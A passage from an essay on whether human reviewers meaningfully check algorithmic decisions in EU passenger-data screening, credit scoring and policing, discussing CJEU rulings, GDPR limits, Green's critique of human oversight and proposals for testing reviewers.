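National Passenger Information Units receive the booking data for flights into and out of the EU a day or two before departure, and check it against police databases and risk criteria. These criteria can include a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay (European Commission, 2020). Staff must review every match by hand before anyone acts on it.

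In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and after review the units passed on 0.11% to the police or other authorities. Reviewers therefore cleared about 81% of the people flagged. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, so reviewers cleared 84%.

These small percentages describe a lot of people. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2021), applied the 2019 rates to 924 million air passengers, a number based on 2018 traffic. On that scale, software would flag about 5.5 million passengers a year. Reviewers would clear 4.4 million and pass on about a million. (The true numbers were probably lower, since not every country collected data on every flight, and frequent flyers count more than once.)

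Without the review, the authorities would have received five times as many names, most of them apparently useless. That is a real achievement, and more than has been documented for most of the systems described so far. But the figures don't show how good the reviewers were. If 1,000 of every 5,900 people flagged were real targets, skilled reviewers and reviewers who drew lots could both pass on 1,100 people.

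| Out of 5,900 people flagged | Skilled reviewers | Reviewers who draw lots |
|---|---|---|
| People passed on | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Real targets among them | 950 | 186 |
| Other people among them | 150 | 914 |
| Real targets cleared by mistake | 50 | 814 |

The reviewers surely did better than random selection, but the published rates don't show how much better. To measure this, the units would need to know what happened to the people they passed on and to at least some of those they cleared. The Commission admits that the national statistics are "not fully standardised", and its published rates don't cover what happened after transfer.

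Reviewers may clear a high share of matches mostly because the matches are poor. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that 111,588 matches in 2019 produced only 1,960 confirmed hits, which means German reviewers cleared about 98%. Many of these matches were between similar names, and a reviewer who has a date of birth can reject a match between "Meyer" and "Maier" without much skill. The high rate doesn't necessarily mean that German reviewers were more careful than reviewers elsewhere.

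Reviewers often have no date of birth to check, because airlines collect booking data for their own purposes. The EDPB warns that this can leave a reviewer unable to confirm or rule out a match. A passport settles the question within seconds. Most passengers from outside the EU show one on arrival anyway, so the units could also check a random sample of the people they had cleared, with almost no inconvenience to anyone, and estimate how many real name matches the reviewers had missed.

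A match with the risk criteria shows only that a booking fits a pattern, so a reviewer can't confirm it or rule it out by checking a passport. The published rates combine these matches with name matches, so they can't be used to calculate a separate error rate for either kind.

The criteria sometimes work. The Commission describes a previously unknown passenger whose booking matched a pattern derived from earlier smugglers and who was carrying 4 kg of heroin. The EDPB was unimpressed by the Commission's 13 case studies, partly because the details weren't public. It also noted that a fugitive in one of them would have been identified at the border anyway.

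### What the Court required

Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the passenger scheme. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) upheld it but interpreted it much more narrowly than governments had. The Court said that at least five in six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019 were false positives, a number it called "fairly substantial". (The Commission's rounded figures for 2019 give a slightly lower share.) The Court concluded that the scheme's suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly.

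The Court took every match that a reviewer rejected to be incorrect. This natural shortcut assumes that the reviewers were right, and the scheme's suitability depends on whether they were.

Parts of the ruling are meant to make the review more than a formality. Countries must give reviewers clear and precise "objective review criteria", as the ruling is quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. According to a summary by IEU Monitoring, the units also may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment without human review. This restriction helps reviewers, who can hardly apply fixed criteria to a system that keeps changing.

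Objective criteria are easy to write for a name match. They could require, for example, that the name, date of birth and passport number all agree. For an odd route, the criteria would have to specify what counts as an innocent explanation and whether the reviewer must look for one. Alek Schott's case, in which a business meeting in Texas explained the route, would have been a good test of such criteria.

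### When the score is the decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation might avoid the restriction by having a person sign whatever the software recommends, or by leaving the final decision to another organisation.

The Court of Justice dealt with the second possibility in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA wouldn't disclose in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA claimed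 it hadn't made the decision.

The ruling doesn't prohibit scores. An automated decision can still be lawful, for instance if a statute authorises it with suitable safeguards. In some of the permitted cases, the person affected has a right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

SCHUFA was about lending, so its effect on policing is uncertain. Green notes that a separate EU directive places similar restrictions on automated decisions in criminal law enforcement, so a lawyer could try the same argument against a police risk score. The lawyer would have to show that officers draw strongly on the score, and frequent agreement between the two wouldn't prove that by itself. The bail study offers a better method. Releases dropped sharply at the score where the algorithm's advice changed, which is hard to explain unless the advice influenced judges.

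VioGén may not require any statistics. Unless an officer raises the risk level, the score largely determines what protection a woman receives.

The EDPS also proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, agencies should presume that the system is automated and design their oversight accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided who could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing charges, but in practice they often followed the rating.

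The GDPR may change too. The Commission has proposed amendments, which were still under negotiation when the Omnibus on AI took effect.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted only decisions made "solely" by machine. Another 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green discusses the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, but most of his argument applies to the version the EU later adopted.

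He argues that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. He cites the London face recognition trials, in which police judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were.

His other objection is that a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because it lets a police chief buy a doubtful system, promise that officers will check its output, and blame them when it fails. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit that later led to a settlement, the companies behind the software blamed its operators. Detroit's police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time.

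The first argument is strong for forecasts, as the bail judges showed. It is weaker for identifications, because a detective who is much worse than software at comparing faces can still check other evidence, for example by calling a suspect's employer.

Green also thinks that even perfect reviewers would be a problem, because they would make it harder to oppose using face recognition or predictive policing at all. This is an objection to the surveillance itself. People who don't want police to scan crowds are entitled to object even if the scans are accurate. But the same argument would apply to almost any improvement to a police tool, so it is a poor reason to leave reviewers badly equipped.

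### Proving that review works

Green would keep human reviewers but require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for a particular decision, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with ordinary volunteers and move on to the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. Once the system was adopted, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it.

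For gun alerts and face matches, the experiment needn't take long. An agency could give a reviewer 50 false alerts and 50 true ones from its records, which would take a little over three hours at two minutes each. The careful reviewer in the invented city would pass about ten of the false alerts and the hurried one about 40, a difference large enough that the test would almost always tell them apart. Mixing the test alerts into a reviewer's ordinary queue would keep her from taking more care than usual.

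Forecasts are much harder to test. The agency would have to wait a year or more for outcomes, and its own actions might change them. It might be unable to prove that its reviewers improve the forecasts, and Green's rule would then keep the system out of use. That seems reasonable if the system would be used to search people or charge them more harshly on a guess. It seems less reasonable for a tool that only offers help, especially since nobody has tested the unaided judgement it would replace either.

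The AI Act says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't clearly require tests like these. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check for effective oversight, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that the screen has an override button, but not that anyone presses it at the right time. If regulators settle for checklists, Green's criticism will apply to the Act almost unchanged.

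### A hearing and someone to answer for it

People may want human review for fairness as well as accuracy. *Better Together* (Corrêa, 2025) links human oversight to fairness, partly because it can help reduce bias and error and partly because it can make particular people accountable. Defenders of review can also argue that a person can consider unusual circumstances and listen to the people affected.

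These are good reasons, but many existing reviews don't serve them. People who review passenger data never speak to the passengers. The Court of Justice said that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so they can decide whether to go to court. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this seems to require telling them about a confirmed match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly did. A right to be heard is most useful before an arrest or within hours of it. Lipps could say a lot about where she had been, but the detective didn't interview her until she had spent five months in jail.

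Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. If the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target had signed every approval, his signatures would have been little help in identifying who had made careful review impossible. Whoever sets the threshold and the time allowed for each case should have to sign for those decisions too.

Green is right that the agency should have to prove its review works, because the people police stop or arrest can't prove whether it does. But the proof should cover more than accuracy, as his critics argue. An agency that says its reviewers add context could record how often they found a fact the system lacked, and one that says they give people a hearing could count how many people had one before anyone acted.
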